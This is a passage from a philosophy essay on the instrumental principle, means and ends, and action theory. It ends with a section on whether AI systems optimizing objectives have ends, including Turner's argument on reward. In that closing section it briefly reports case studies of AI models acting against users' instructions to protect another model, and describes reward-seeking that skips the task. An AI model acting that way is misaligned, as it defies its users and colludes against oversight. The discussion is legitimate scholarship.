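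Wallace agrees that agents do more than undergo their desires, and that a choice must be something a person could fail to carry out. He also accepts that judgements about reasons are general. If someone thinks that being in the mood for an action film gives her a reason to see the latest John Woo film, she is committed to thinking that the same mood would give her a similar reason on other evenings. But he denies that every choice rests on such a judgement.

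One of Wallace's examples is a teacher who is tempted to go to the beach on the first warm day of the summer term. It occurs to her that a day in the surf would be pleasant, but she does not accept that this gives her any reason to skip the class she is due to teach. She goes anyway. Other people act out of anger or bitterness and choose something because it seems bad. Wallace thinks both cases are possible because people can have a tempting thought without believing it. The teacher chooses a plan, which can be general enough that she could fail to carry it out but need not be a principle about what she has reason to do.

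Korsgaard has suggested that people in such cases treat the moment as an exception. Wallace replies that this could mean two things. If the teacher decides it is all right to give in just this once, she is no longer acting against her own judgement. If she still thinks it is wrong and goes anyway, her choice does not involve a law that approves of going.

Korsgaard's account of addiction suggests a possible answer. She thinks that an addict who tells himself one more dose will do no harm is usually concealing a loss of self-control that has already happened. The teacher's excuse might likewise come after her choice. But that would further weaken the claim that she was following a law when she chose, because her approval would come too late to be part of the choice.

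Wallace calls the skill with which people pursue ends they disapprove of "cleverness", and his example is the great ingenuity that procrastinators bring to avoiding worthwhile tasks. Suppose the teacher fully intends to go to the beach, knows that she must catch the noon bus, and stays sitting at the stop as the bus leaves. She seems just as incoherent as the woman who missed her train, even though she sees nothing good about the trip. If people had to take the means only to ends they endorsed, she would not be incoherent. This is strong evidence that the instrumental principle applies to ends whether or not the agent thinks that any norm supports them.

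### Does a single lapse threaten agency?

Korsgaard also claims that the instrumental principle is part of being an agent. In one of her examples, a student called Jeremy sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless, so he goes for a walk. A book in a shop attracts him, but before he finds it he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without having the beer, but his head hurts too much to study. Korsgaard thought that if a person's whole life were like this, there would be only one impulse after another, with no one there to will anything.

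Jeremy, however, is a strange example of neglecting the means. He lacks resolve, but he seems to change his mind each time, which the wide form of the instrumental principle allows.

Korsgaard could reply that this is why norms for ends are necessary. If a person could always escape the charge of neglecting the means by saying that she had changed her mind, no one could ever be shown to violate the instrumental principle. So something must hold her to her end. This is perhaps the best argument for Korsgaard's conclusion, but a fact about the person's psychology could hold her to her end as well as a norm could. If a hotel guest keeps looking at the window, rejects every plan that involves staying, and curses himself for not moving, we have good grounds for saying that he still intends to escape, without also supposing that he ought to intend it.

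Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver have raised a different objection, that a single lapse does not end someone's agency, even if nobody could be an agent while *always* neglecting the means to their ends. Broome's singing guest may have taken suitable means to his ends for forty years. His lapse kills him only because the hotel is on fire. If he had neglected the means to catching a train instead, he would have been as much an agent afterwards as before. Yet he would have been irrational in both cases. The requirement applies on every occasion, so its explanation must too, and the danger of losing one's agency altogether does not arise on every occasion.

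Korsgaard can avoid this problem because her constitutive account allows for willing that is defective but still counts as willing. She compared the principles of reason to the rules of English grammar, and a grammatical mistake is a mistake even though it does not threaten the speaker's ability to speak. If willing is like this, a lapse is a fault because of the activity the person is engaged in, not because of what would happen if the lapses continued.

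*Teleology and Normativity* (Silverstein 2016) explains the general strategy behind constitutive accounts by asking why a ladder should have rungs. Without them, nobody could climb it. If someone then asks why people should be able to climb it, the only answer is that this is what a ladder is for, and anyone who doesn't see this doesn't know what a ladder is. Constitutivists hope to end the demand for justifications of our actions in the same way, by appealing to what action is.

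In her later work, Korsgaard held that the function of action is to constitute the agent, or make her into a unified self, and that a good action is one that does this well. Silverstein objects that if the same thing makes something an action and makes it a good action, there can be no bad actions. Aristotle, whom Korsgaard follows here, accepted a similar result for eyes. He held that a blind eye is an eye in name only, which means it is not a defective eye. By the same reasoning, behaviour that fails to constitute an agent is not a defective action, because it is not an action at all.

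Korsgaard answered that being an action is a matter of degree. An action that unifies the agent poorly is less of an action, and to that extent a bad one. But Silverstein points out that the standard applies only to actions, so the worse someone behaves, the less it applies to her. He quotes Railton's remark that dismissing such a person as not one of us "is xenophobia, not criticism". Korsgaard's answer also leaves no room for a practical counterpart to a false belief, which is entirely a belief and entirely incorrect. The hotel guest seems to provide one, since he fully intends to live and completely neglects the means.

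Constitutivists could avoid this problem by separating a thing's purpose from what it does. A building can be *for* sheltering people and still leak. Similarly, if an intention is for getting something done, the guest's intention would fail at its purpose and still be an intention. However, having an aim does not by itself show that a norm applies. A bomb is for killing people, but it does not follow that anyone has a reason to set it off. Silverstein thinks constitutivism can be rescued only by adding an account of what reasons are in non-normative terms. Mechanists would welcome such an account, but it, rather than constitutivism, would then provide most of the explanation.

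David Enoch doubts that the gap can be closed. He imagines a "shmagent", someone who accepts that agents must follow certain principles but asks why he should be an agent. Constitutivists usually reply that he cannot help being one, since even asking the question is an action. Enoch answers that this does not give him a reason to care. A person who somehow could not stop playing chess might still have no reason to checkmate anyone. This objection has less force against the instrumental principle than it might seem to, because the hotel guest already cares about living. We can show him that he is failing at something he is trying to do, which we cannot show the reluctant chess player. This may still not give him a reason to move, and Broome and Raz would both say that it does not.

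### The case for self-sufficiency

*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends the view that there could be instrumental norms even if there were no others, and attributes it to Kant. It traces how such a norm arises in the thinking of someone who is determined to lose twenty pounds:

1. She is determined to lose the weight, and does not merely wish to.
2. She therefore has to assume that there is some means she can take.
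3. She concludes that the only one is to give up chocolate.
4. She cannot consistently remain determined to lose weight and be unwilling to do what it takes, so from her point of view it is necessary to want to give up chocolate.
5. She notices that she does not automatically want this, because she often has a strong urge to eat some.
6. She therefore experiences the necessity as a demand, or a "technical ought".

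The demand disappears if she decides that she would rather stay as she is. It does not depend on her having a duty to be slim, or on a general principle that people ought to take the means to their ends, such as the one Hill found in Kant.

This suggests a reply to Korsgaard's claim that a reason for the means presupposes a reason for the end. A person may have an "objective" reason for an end, which refers to some norm, or only a "subjective" one, which is her preference for pursuing it. She can have a subjective reason even if she knows the end is imprudent or immoral. If a subjective reason is enough for the technical "ought" to apply, instrumental norms do not depend on norms for ends. Prudence or morality could still override them. If a diet were ruining someone's health, she would have a technical "ought" to skip the chocolate and a prudential "ought" to give up the diet. The second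 would take precedence without making the first false.

The weakest part of the story is the last step. The dieter's urge explains why she experiences the necessity as a demand, but people can feel demands that have no authority over them, as when someone feels that he must check the stove a fifth time. If she would really be at fault for eating the chocolate, it must be because of the inconsistency in the fourth step. So the account does need a norm of consistency, but this norm is about how her attitudes fit together, and she can comply with it whatever her ends are.

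A comparison with belief seems to support this result. Consistency can be a logical requirement even if there is nothing in particular that everyone must believe. Korsgaard could answer that there are norms for adopting beliefs, such as following the evidence, and that consistency might not matter much without them. If beliefs had nothing to do with truth, it is hard to see why contradictory ones would be a problem. Perhaps there must be a similar standard for adopting ends.

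Wallace's example of the teacher is a reason to doubt this. She can choose an end she thinks is bad, whereas it is much harder to believe something one thinks is false. Wallace argues that choices therefore do not involve the same normative commitments as beliefs. If he is right, an intention can fail simply because the person doesn't carry it out, even if it was never a good intention to have.

### Can a Humean constructivist accept the principle alone?

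Sharon Street accepts the instrumental principle but rejects all required ends. As a constructivist, she thinks there are no facts about reasons independent of what people value. What someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values. Street calls her view Humean because she thinks these values could be almost anything. She accepts that if the Roman emperor Caligula valued torturing people above all else, and this fitted with all his other values and beliefs, he would have reason to torture them.

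Street argues that the instrumental principle is part of what valuing is, and her explanation does not appeal to any universal end. Suppose someone says that he has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that he can do so only by taking a plane, and that he has no reason at all to take a plane. If he understands what he is saying, we will doubt that he really thinks he has reason to get to Rome.

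Korsgaard is also a constructivist, but she argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity, because it is the source of those reasons. Street objects that "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity" could mean two things. It might state a truth about reasons that holds whatever anyone values, but constructivists do not believe in such truths. Or it might state a truth about concepts, like "to be a parent, you must have children". A childless man is not a parent, but he has not made a mistake. Likewise, someone who took nothing to be a reason would not be a faulty agent, because he would not be an agent.

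A Kantian can raise the same dilemma for Street's own principle. If the principle is a truth about the concept of valuing, then the traveller who sees no reason to take the plane does not value getting to Rome, so he has not made a mistake either. Street can reply that the connection holds only for someone who has the whole matter clearly in mind. People who are tired or distracted can value an end and overlook what follows from it, so they can violate the principle.

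Some Kantians go further and argue, drawing on Alan Gewirth, that the instrumental principle itself leads to reasons that everyone has. People need certain things, such as being alive, in order to do anything. Even someone who intends to kill himself has to be alive to do it. So everyone who has an end has a reason to preserve the conditions of action, whatever that end is. On this view, anyone who accepts the instrumental principle has already accepted reasons that do not depend on particular desires.

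The argument establishes less than Korsgaard wanted. It shows at most that all ends share some means, and people need those means only for as long as their ends require them. If a man's last remaining end will take an hour to achieve, the argument gives him no reason to want to be alive tomorrow. It also gives no one a reason to adopt an end, so Street can accept it and still deny that reason requires any end.

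Street's principle is limited because it connects judgements about reasons only with other judgements about reasons. Broome's guest may judge that he has conclusive reason to live and conclusive reason to go through the window. He then satisfies the principle, but he still does not intend to go. Wallace's teacher does not judge that she has a reason to go to the beach, so the principle does not apply to her. A Humean constructivist can therefore consistently accept a requirement on means without accepting one on ends, but she needs something more to explain what is wrong with a person who intends an end and neglects the means.

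### Hampton's argument from authority

Finlay reports in *Against All Reason?* that Jean Hampton, like Korsgaard, thought a coherent instrumental norm presupposes other norms of reason. In *The Authority of Reason*, published after her death in 1996, she also argued that requirements on means have the same kind of authority as moral requirements, so that nobody can accept one and reject the other as unscientific.

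Hampton argued against naturalists who think science has no place for moral norms but accept that people ought to take the means to their ends. These naturalists usually object that moral norms claim an objective authority, which binds people whether or not they care. Hampton thought it surprisingly hard to say precisely what is unscientific about this, and she devoted the book's first chapter, *Naturalism and Moral Reasons* (published online in 2009), to attempting it on their behalf. But she argued that whatever the problem is, "you ought to take the means" has it too. The calculating being's end determines what it ought to do (buy timber), but does not explain why it ought to do it.

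The naturalist may say that the authority comes from the being's desire for a boat. Hampton replied that an "ought" that depends on a desire is not itself a desire. If the being buys timber because it recognises the "ought", the "ought" has the same kind of force that moral philosophers claim for "you ought to keep your promises".

The being can escape the norm by giving up the boat, whereas nobody can escape morality by giving something up. This difference concerns who has to comply, not what kind of authority the norm has. Traffic law is still law, even though it applies only to people who use the roads and they can escape most of it by staying at home.

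A better reply is that naturalists already rely on norms of logic whenever they argue for anything. If they can accept that people ought not to accept the premises of a valid argument while denying its conclusion, they can accept the instrumental principle too. Hampton could answer that the naturalist has only found another norm with objective authority. That seems right, and it makes it harder to object to moral norms merely because they have such authority, but it does not show that there are any moral norms. Someone who believes in magnetic fields can no longer reject ghosts just for being invisible, but he may have other grounds for rejecting them. The naturalist can likewise say that we cannot do without consistency in thought and action, and that nobody has made an equally good case for morality.

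Hampton's argument is therefore better at removing an objection to moral norms than at establishing them. It is compatible with a calculating being that has to take the means to its ends but has no moral duties, as long as its failure to buy timber is a failure by an objective standard. The result is still significant for a mechanist, who cannot avoid the problem of explaining authority by restricting practical reason to means and ends.

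A sceptic can accept everything Hampton says about the connection between the two norms and conclude that we should give up both. Finlay does this in *Against All Reason?*. Hampton and Korsgaard argue that since there is an instrumental norm, there must be others. Finlay replies that there are no others, so there is no instrumental norm either, which he calls "their modus ponens being my modus tollens". *Practical Nihilism* points out that the structure of Korsgaard's essay invites this response. She placed the instrumentalist between nihilists, who deny that there are any reasons for action, and Kantians, who believe in categorical ones. She argued that any reason to move from nihilism to instrumentalism is also a reason to move on to Kant, and that any objection the instrumentalist makes to the Kantian also applies to instrumentalism. A reader who finds the objections more convincing than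 the reasons will return to nihilism.

The sceptic's position is consistent, but it is hard to confine to action. If the objection to the instrumental norm is that it has objective authority, the same objection applies to norms of evidence and logic, and the sceptic cannot claim that we *ought*, in that sense, to accept his argument. Finlay, who thinks that every "ought" is relative to some end, can reply that people ought to accept his conclusion if they want to believe what is true. But suppose someone wants this, sees that the argument is sound and still refuses to accept the conclusion. She is in the same position as the guest on the windowsill, and Finlay must either deny that there could be such a person or say that she is not violating any requirement.

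## Do accounts that begin from action describe means and ends differently?

Most explanations of what is wrong with the guest on the windowsill start from what he wants, believes or wills, then look for what should connect these attitudes to his going through the window. Some philosophers start instead from what a person is doing. For them, the relation of means to end holds first between actions, such as breaking eggs and making an omelette, and we understand wanting and intending through that relation.

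### Anscombe's pumping man

This approach comes largely from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). As Frey (2023) explains, Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where a positive answer gives a reason for acting. The question applies if a man who is asked why he is sawing answers that he is making a table, but not if he answers that he didn't know he was sawing. He may also know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank or that the saw is squeaking, so the same action can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others.

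Anscombe's main example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house. She gives four descriptions of what he is doing: moving his arm up and down (A), operating a pump (B), filling the house's water supply (C), and poisoning the people who live there (D). Each description after A explains why he is doing what the previous one describes by giving his intention in doing it, and D gives the intention of them all. He may also hope that better rulers will replace the ones he kills.

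These descriptions form an order of means and ends, but the man makes one movement rather than performing four actions, each causing the next. In these circumstances, moving his arm is pumping, and pumping is poisoning. Causes still matter, because he would not be poisoning anyone if the pipe led somewhere else. But they do not explain why the descriptions form this order, or why "making the saw squeak" does not belong in the carpenter's order.

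Anscombe then imagined a man who knows the water is poisoned but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. He does not intend to poison the household, though his arm moves as the poisoner's does and the same people die. She asked whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. It would be hard to believe him if he had gone out of his way to find poisoned water. We could also apply a version of psychologists' test on rats. If someone cleaned the water supply, the hired man would go on pumping and the poisoner would stop. A mechanist can accept this difference, which presumably has some basis in the two men's brains.

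The order of means and ends is limited in both directions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Anscombe held that flexing his arm muscles is not normally a further intentional action of the man's, since he cannot say how he does it. In the other direction, she thought that the whole action needs a point, such as pleasure, health or a better future, if we are to understand it as an action at all.

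Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it, extending the idea that we usually know how our limbs are arranged without looking. She imagined someone who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting reports. If the building does not match what he thinks is happening, the mistake may lie in the work, whereas an observer's mistake would lie in what he thought. Ozaltun argues that Anscombe meant this *practical knowledge* to be about what actually happens, not only what the agent is trying to bring about.

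Davidson doubted that acting intentionally requires such knowledge. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is coming out, but if it is, he is making it intentionally. A defender of Anscombe can reply that he would normally check the copies and press again if one were too faint, so he knows that he is making ten copies, though he does not yet know that he will succeed on the first try. This reply is less convincing if he has only one chance. Knowledge without observation seems to be normally part of intentional action but may be missing in particular cases.

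### Thompson on eggs and omelettes

Michael Thompson drew a more radical conclusion from Anscombe's "Why?" questions. He called an explanation *sophisticated* if it explains an action by a state of mind, as in "I'm breaking eggs because I want to make an omelette," and *naive* if it explains the action by another action, as in "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette." Bianchin writes in *Intentions and Intentionality* that in a naive explanation, the action explained is a proper part of the action that explains it.

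Thompson thought that the naive explanation was more basic than the sophisticated one, not just a loose way of giving it. His argument depends on the difference between "I made an omelette" and "I was making an omelette". Only the first implies that there was an omelette at some point, since I might have been interrupted while making it. A whole action can therefore explain its parts while most of it has yet to happen.

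Thompson imagined people who give only naive explanations. A cook among them is making a salad and will toss it at the end. If she can only describe the tossing as something she is doing because she is making a salad, she will have to say that she is tossing it and also, since she hasn't started, that she isn't. To avoid this, her community might introduce expressions like "I'm going to", "I intend to" and "I want to", which show how far an action has progressed. Thompson concluded that these expressions do not name inner states that cause the action. He compared the usual view, that they do, to a theory that treats every barter as two purchases, with credit extended and debts cancelled, even though people can barter without having money.

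This shows that talk of wanting *could* have begun as a way of keeping track of actions, but the origin of a word does not determine what the word refers to. People first talked about heat to describe how things feel, and heat still turned out to have an underlying physical nature. The woman who intends to catch a train but never leaves her chair is also a difficult case for Thompson, who treats an intention as a stage of an action, because it is not clear that she has begun any action.

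*Naive and sophisticated action theories* (Speaks 2009) sets out a more direct objection from causal theorists. Someone says that he is getting a knife because he is making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, then discovers that there is no jelly. He was not making the sandwich, so the naive explanation was false. But he still got the knife for a reason, most obviously that he wanted to make a sandwich. Someone who had jelly would hardly have a different kind of reason, so that person's reason must also be that he wanted to make a sandwich.

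Thompson replied that this argument would prove too much. If all the knives are dirty, the man does not get a knife either. By the same reasoning, what he had reason to do cannot depend on his success, so people have reasons only to *try* to get knives and never to get them, which Thompson thought absurd. Speaks is not sure that it is, and points out that even if it is, this does not show what is wrong with the original argument. Thompson also replied that wanting and intending are less like beliefs, and more like actions in progress, than the objection assumes. This works well for a cook who is interrupted by the phone after breaking two eggs, but less well if there was never any jelly, since it is then doubtful that the man was making a sandwich at all.

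Thompson also needs to answer Davidson's question about "because". A man who exercises only because his friend asked him along may also be losing weight. "He is exercising" and "he is losing weight" are both true, and his exercise is physically part of how he loses the weight. But "he is exercising because he is losing weight" is false, so Thompson needs to say what makes one action part of another in the sense that would make the "because" true. We could ask the man why he is exercising, though people can be wrong about their reasons. Or we could ask whether he would stop if he reached his ideal weight or if his friend went home. These are good tests, but they concern what his behaviour depends on, and a causal theorist will say that this dependence is what they meant by a cause.

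Thompson's naive account handles the climber whose hands loosen from nerves better than causal theories do. On this account, his slip is not a deliberate release because it is not a step in anything he is doing. The drawback is that the account has to start with the idea of doing something intentionally and cannot explain that idea in simpler terms.

Thompson also proposed that someone is doing one thing intentionally exactly when she is doing something else *because* she is doing it. The cook is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette, so she is making the omelette intentionally. But she is breaking the eggs intentionally too, so she must be doing something else because she is breaking them, and so on without end. Thompson accepted that every intentional action contains infinitely many others, but denied that the cook must have thought of them all in advance. Anscombe's version,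 in which the series stops at the movement of an arm, is easier to believe.

Candace Vogler argues from the structure of action that rationality places a requirement on means but not on ends. On her view, someone who has a reason to do something almost always has a *calculative* reason, which is that doing it is a step towards completing an action or a part of that action. A cook who obsessively goes on chopping nuts after finishing the salad is irrational because the chopping is no longer a step towards anything. Other kinds of reason are optional, so a person can be thoroughly vicious and entirely rational. Korsgaard also derives norms from what action is, but she thinks that only a person who acts on universal principles really acts. Since each builds a theory of reason on a view of action that the other rejects, neither can settle their disagreement by appealing to the nature of action.

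### A book that never gets finished

If breaking eggs is rational because it is part of making an omelette, it is hard to see how anyone could neglect a means. A guest who sits singing on a windowsill, for example, does not seem to be escaping at all. Sergio Tenenbaum avoids this problem by treating the pursuit of an end as something that continues over time, with gaps. The guest may have tried the stairs and then crossed the room to the window, actions that make sense only as part of an escape, so he can still be pursuing that end, badly, while he sits there.

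*Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum, 2023) describes intentional actions as both the starting points and the results of instrumental reasoning. For example, a person reasons from "I am making a cake" to "I am making the batter". Decision theory starts instead from a person's preferences at a moment, and by its standard she should choose the option with the greatest expected utility. Tenenbaum gives the example of spacing out on the subway. He was riding it to get to work, and he did that perfectly well. But at every moment he could have graded a paper, read a novel or moved to a slightly better seat, and if any of these had greater utility, he fell short of the decision theorist's ideal.

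Most ends are also indeterminate. Someone baking a cake has not settled exactly how good it must be or when it must be ready. If she stops to listen to the radio, one more second of listening will never ruin the cake, but if she keeps listening for that reason, she will never finish baking it.

The same thing can happen over years. Suppose a woman is writing a book and has a thousand free mornings in which to do it. Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, sets out Tenenbaum's conditions for such a case:

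1. Finishing the book takes many separate sessions of work.
2. No single session is necessary, because the book would still get written if she missed that one.
3. On many mornings there is something else she would rather do, given how little difference the session is likely to make.
4. If she does the other thing every time she prefers it, she will not write the book.
5. On every morning when she could work, she would rather work than never write the book at all.

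She takes the first morning off, which is reasonable. The same reasoning applies on the second morning and the five-hundredth. After a thousand mornings she has not written the book, though she never stopped wanting to and nothing prevented her.

The instrumental principle does not explain what went wrong, because on each morning she correctly believed that working *that* morning was not necessary. A principle requiring her to satisfy her strongest preference each morning would have required her to take the day off. But it would be arbitrary to require her to work on any particular morning, such as the 412th. Tenenbaum concludes that she was permitted to work on any morning even though she preferred not to, and was required to use this permission often enough. She violated this requirement over the whole period without violating it on any particular morning. This illustrates his *nonsupervenience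 thesis*, that a person's rationality over a period does not depend solely on her rationality at each moment in it.

Tenenbaum uses Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer to answer the objection that there must have been a last morning on which she could still have saved the book, even if nobody could identify it. A woman wears a device that gives her electric shocks, and she receives $100,000 each time she permanently raises the setting by an amount she can barely feel, if at all. Every increase seems worth the money, but at the highest settings she would gladly give it all back to be free of the pain. On the decision theorist's view, there must be a last setting at which she may stop. Now suppose that someone's bad back already causes exactly as much pain as that setting, and a company offers her $100,000, just once, to accept an imperceptible increase. It would be odd to call her irrational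 for accepting. Tenenbaum infers that no single increase is a bad bargain. The self-torturer's problem is that her choice belongs to a series that threatens her end of living without much pain. He adds that repeated gambles can produce similar puzzles without any vague boundaries.

Andreou agrees that the writer's failure has to be understood over time but doubts that she was rational at every moment. Even if taking one morning off is harmless, she may already be frittering away her chance to write the book that morning. Frittering it away takes much longer than a morning, but she can be in the middle of doing it, just as someone can be making a cake when she turns on the oven, even if the kitchen then burns down. The writer may then be irrational that morning because of the larger thing she is doing. This seems right about the later mornings, when a friend could truthfully tell her that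 she was wasting her chance. It is less plausible about the first, unless she was already disposed to keep taking mornings off.

A mechanist need not object to any of this. Tenenbaum denies that a person's rationality over a period depends only on her rationality at each moment, but not that it depends on her physical state throughout the period. His book is more of a problem for accounts based on whether one desire and one belief at an instant produced the right movement. A causal account of the writer would have to include how she manages her time over years.

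Tenenbaum also argues that someone can be instrumentally deficient without violating any principle. In his example, two cowards set out to find the Holy Grail and learn that a murderous rabbit guards the path. Sticker keeps the end, but spends the rest of his life taking a few steps towards the rabbit and running away. Shifter decides that she never needed the Grail and goes home. Only Sticker neglects the means to an end he still has. But if Shifter drops every end as soon as it becomes dangerous, she has a poor capacity for pursuing ends. This helps with the complaint that the wide form of the instrumental principle is too lenient about giving up ends. Shifter complies with the principle each time she gives one up, but her cowardice still limits what she can achieve.

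A theory that begins from action has more difficulty explaining the irrationality of people who have not yet begun to act. Someone may intend to write a book next year, know that she must apply for leave this week, and not apply. She is already incoherent, though she has not started writing. Tenenbaum can count preparation as an early part of pursuing the end, but she may not have prepared either. If her intention alone is enough to make her irrational, then at least some instrumental irrationality lies in attitudes rather than in action.

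### A rule for the will

Fix also thinks philosophers have misstated what people must do about their ends. *The Instrumental Rule* (2020) argues that the rule requires us to take means that *actually suffice* for our ends, rather than to intend means that we believe are necessary. This is closer to how people think when they act. The woman who wants to catch her train is looking for a way to get to the station in time, whether or not it is the only way.

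This rests on a view called *practical cognitivism*, which holds that practical reason is the will itself. Despite its name, it does not treat failures of will as failures of belief. When someone concludes that she is to leave now, her conclusion *is* her intention to leave, so no further step is needed between her intellect and her will. The instrumental rule then describes what the will does when it works well, much as the rules of addition describe what people do when they add correctly. Carroll's regress does not start, because she does not first accept the rule and then need a reason to apply it.

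The driver who takes the wrong interstate to Memphis violates this rule, since the road will not get him there. His attitudes are coherent, but we can still call his action a mistake without calling him irrational, just as a false belief can be a mistake even when someone has good evidence for it. The guest on the windowsill is also making a mistake, though not because of bad information. The rule does not explain why his mistake is irrational and the driver's is not. To explain that, we still seem to need to say something about how attitudes fit together.

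A mechanist who accepts this account still has to say what makes taking the wrong road a misfire of the will.

### Working out what the end is

So far, the person has known what she was pursuing and only had to find a way to get it. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Many readers took this to mean that we can deliberate only about what would cause our ends to come about. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, David Wiggins argued that Aristotle's phrase, literally "the things towards the end", also covers whatever would *count* as achieving the end. For someone who wants to live a worthwhile life, the difficulty is working out what such a life would be, rather than finding techniques for producing one.

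The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a simpler example from Bernard Williams. If we want to be entertained this evening, we have to decide what the entertainment will be before we can ask how to get tickets. Seeing a play would make up the entertaining evening rather than cause it. Playing one measure also helps make up the playing of a sonata, but the composer has already settled which measures belong to it, while nobody has settled what belongs to a good evening.

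Talbot Brewer thinks that in the most valuable activities this work never ends. Two friends might ride motorcycles to Las Vegas one year and find themselves buying plants together a few years later. They learned what their friendship was about by taking part in it, perhaps through the disappointing trip, rather than by starting with a complete idea of it and then looking for ways to produce it.

A Humean can explain much of this causally. We imagine a comedy and a concert, notice which one appeals to us, and so learn what would satisfy the vague desire we began with. This explanation seems adequate for an evening out, but it is less satisfying for the friends, whose desires change as they come to understand their friendship better. The Humean has to say what makes their later understanding better, and not just later. He might say that it is the one they would keep after more experience. If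 so, specifying an end requires only desires and facts about how they would develop. But if some specifications are better regardless of what the friends would come to want, then causal knowledge is not enough for deliberation, even about ends people already have.

### MacIntyre on effectiveness and practices

Alasdair MacIntyre thought that the view of deliberation as only a search for causes was the product of a particular history, though someone who holds it might regard it as simply what practical reasoning is. In *After Virtue* (1981), he argued that Aristotle's followers explained human actions by the goods people aimed at, so a full description of an action had to mention those goods. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, scientists stopped explaining nature by its ends, and philosophers began to ask for the same kind of explanation of human beings. Their ideal was a set of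 laws that linked human behaviour to earlier conditions and left out intentions and reasons.

MacIntyre thought that this ideal also changed what people expected of expertise. Someone who knew the laws of behaviour could produce the behaviour he wanted, for any purpose, by arranging the right conditions. Managers and officials came to claim authority from this kind of knowledge. They took their ends as given and offered only effectiveness, which they presented as morally neutral. But MacIntyre held that social science had never discovered the laws they needed, partly because people invent things that nobody could have predicted. To predict the invention of the wheel, for example, someone would already have had to think of it. Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre, Management, and the Possibility of Virtuous Work* reports that he called managerial effectiveness a "contemporary moral fiction" but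 later praised the early managers of the BBC for giving programme-makers the space and resources to pursue their own ends.

He contrasted this kind of effectiveness with what people do in a *practice*, a complex cooperative activity such as chess, farming or medicine that has its own standards of excellence. His example is a child who is paid in sweets to play chess, with more sweets if he wins. The sweets are an *external* good, which the child could get in many other ways, and as long as they are all he wants, he has every reason to cheat. In time he may come to enjoy the strategic imagination and analytical skill that chess demands, which are *internal* goods. He can get these only by playing chess or something like it, so cheating would only deprive him of them.

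MacIntyre's history is the most direct argument that instrumental rationality depends on mechanist explanation. If the two developed together, the idea of taking effective means to any end whatever may make no sense without mechanist explanation.

But the concept of neutral effectiveness is older than mechanism. Aristotle described cleverness as the skill of achieving whatever aim one has, and thought it praiseworthy only if the aim was good. He also noted that a doctor's knowledge enables him to make people ill as well as healthy. MacIntyre's history is better evidence that mechanism helped persuade people that cleverness is all there is to practical reason. Effectiveness also does not always require knowing laws of human behaviour. The woman who wants to catch her train needs only a timetable, though a manager who claims to control a workforce may need such laws.

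A causal theorist can also accommodate the young chess player. When he wanted sweets, cheating was a means to his end. Now he wants to play well, and cheating is not a means to that. Only his end has changed, not the relation between means and ends. This answer is correct, but MacIntyre would add that the child could not have formed the new end before he learned from other players what good chess was, so no one could have worked out what he had reason to pursue from the desires he brought to the game. This point is about where ends come from, so it supports Korsgaard's view that ends need norms more than it supports the view that means depend on mechanism.

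### Do any of these accounts deny physical causes?

These accounts are all compatible with a person's bodily movements having physical causes. Anscombe allowed that the pumping man does not contract his muscles as a separate intentional action, so a physiologist could explain the contractions without contradicting the man's answer to "Why?". Thompson's claim is about which explanations of action are basic, and Tenenbaum's is about how to judge actions that take time. MacIntyre came closest to rejecting mechanism, but he held that human behaviour could be unpredictable in the ways he described and still be fully determined.

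They do reject the idea that we can say what someone is doing, and why, by finding an inner state and tracing its effects. So they still have to answer Kim's question about how two explanations of the same movement are related. If the cook's hand moves both because she is making an omelette and because certain neurons fired, it is not enough to say, as Melden did, that the explanations belong to different subjects.

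A better answer is that making an omelette is a physical process that takes several minutes and includes the firing of those neurons. The naive explanation relates the movement of the cook's hand to the whole process, while the neural explanation describes what produced the movement at that moment. The two are compatible, just as we can explain a breaking wave by the incoming tide and also describe its water molecules. But a tide has no aim, so the comparison does not explain what makes the cook's process a pursuit of an omelette. A causal theorist would look for the answer in how her brain guides her hands and corrects their mistakes, and neither Anscombe nor Thompson rules out finding part of it there.

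## Does an AI system that optimizes an objective have an end?

A computer can guide a robot arm through breaking eggs and correct the arm's mistakes, much as a brain guides a cook's hands. Engineers can inspect every step the computer takes, and they usually choose its objective themselves. It is still not obvious that the objective is the system's end, because people use "objective" for at least three different things.

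To train a system, engineers run a program that adjusts the numbers governing its responses so as to raise a reward or lower a measure of error. That reward or measure is the *training objective*. Once the system is in use, somebody gives it an *instruction*, such as to find a cheap flight to Rome. An observer may then explain what it does by an *explanatory goal*, perhaps that it is trying to reach the end of the booking form as quickly as possible. Training objectives and instructions are both stated objectives, which designers or users can write down. Only the explanatory goal resembles an end, because it is what the system would be trying to bring about.

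The goal that explains an AI system's behavior can differ from the instructions it was given. In case studies from summer 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, described models that acted on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

### Reward as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and people often say that it learns to maximize reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that we should not infer that the trained system seeks reward. In the kind of training Turner discussed, a reward strengthens whatever processing led to it, so the trained system need not represent the reward or pursue it.

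Turner called a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose engineers reward a robot for eating pizza. A reward optimizer would take the reward and leave the pizza, whereas a robot that had come to pursue pizza would eat it even if the reward were switched off. The two robots could have behaved identically throughout training. MacIntyre's young chess player, who starts out playing for sweets, is a human parallel.

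Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without learning to predict its consequences. Critics replied that even these methods can produce a system that does its own learning and planning, and that such a system might pursue reward. The argument therefore shows that the training objective does not determine which goal explains the system's behaviour, but it does not rule out that the two sometimes coincide.

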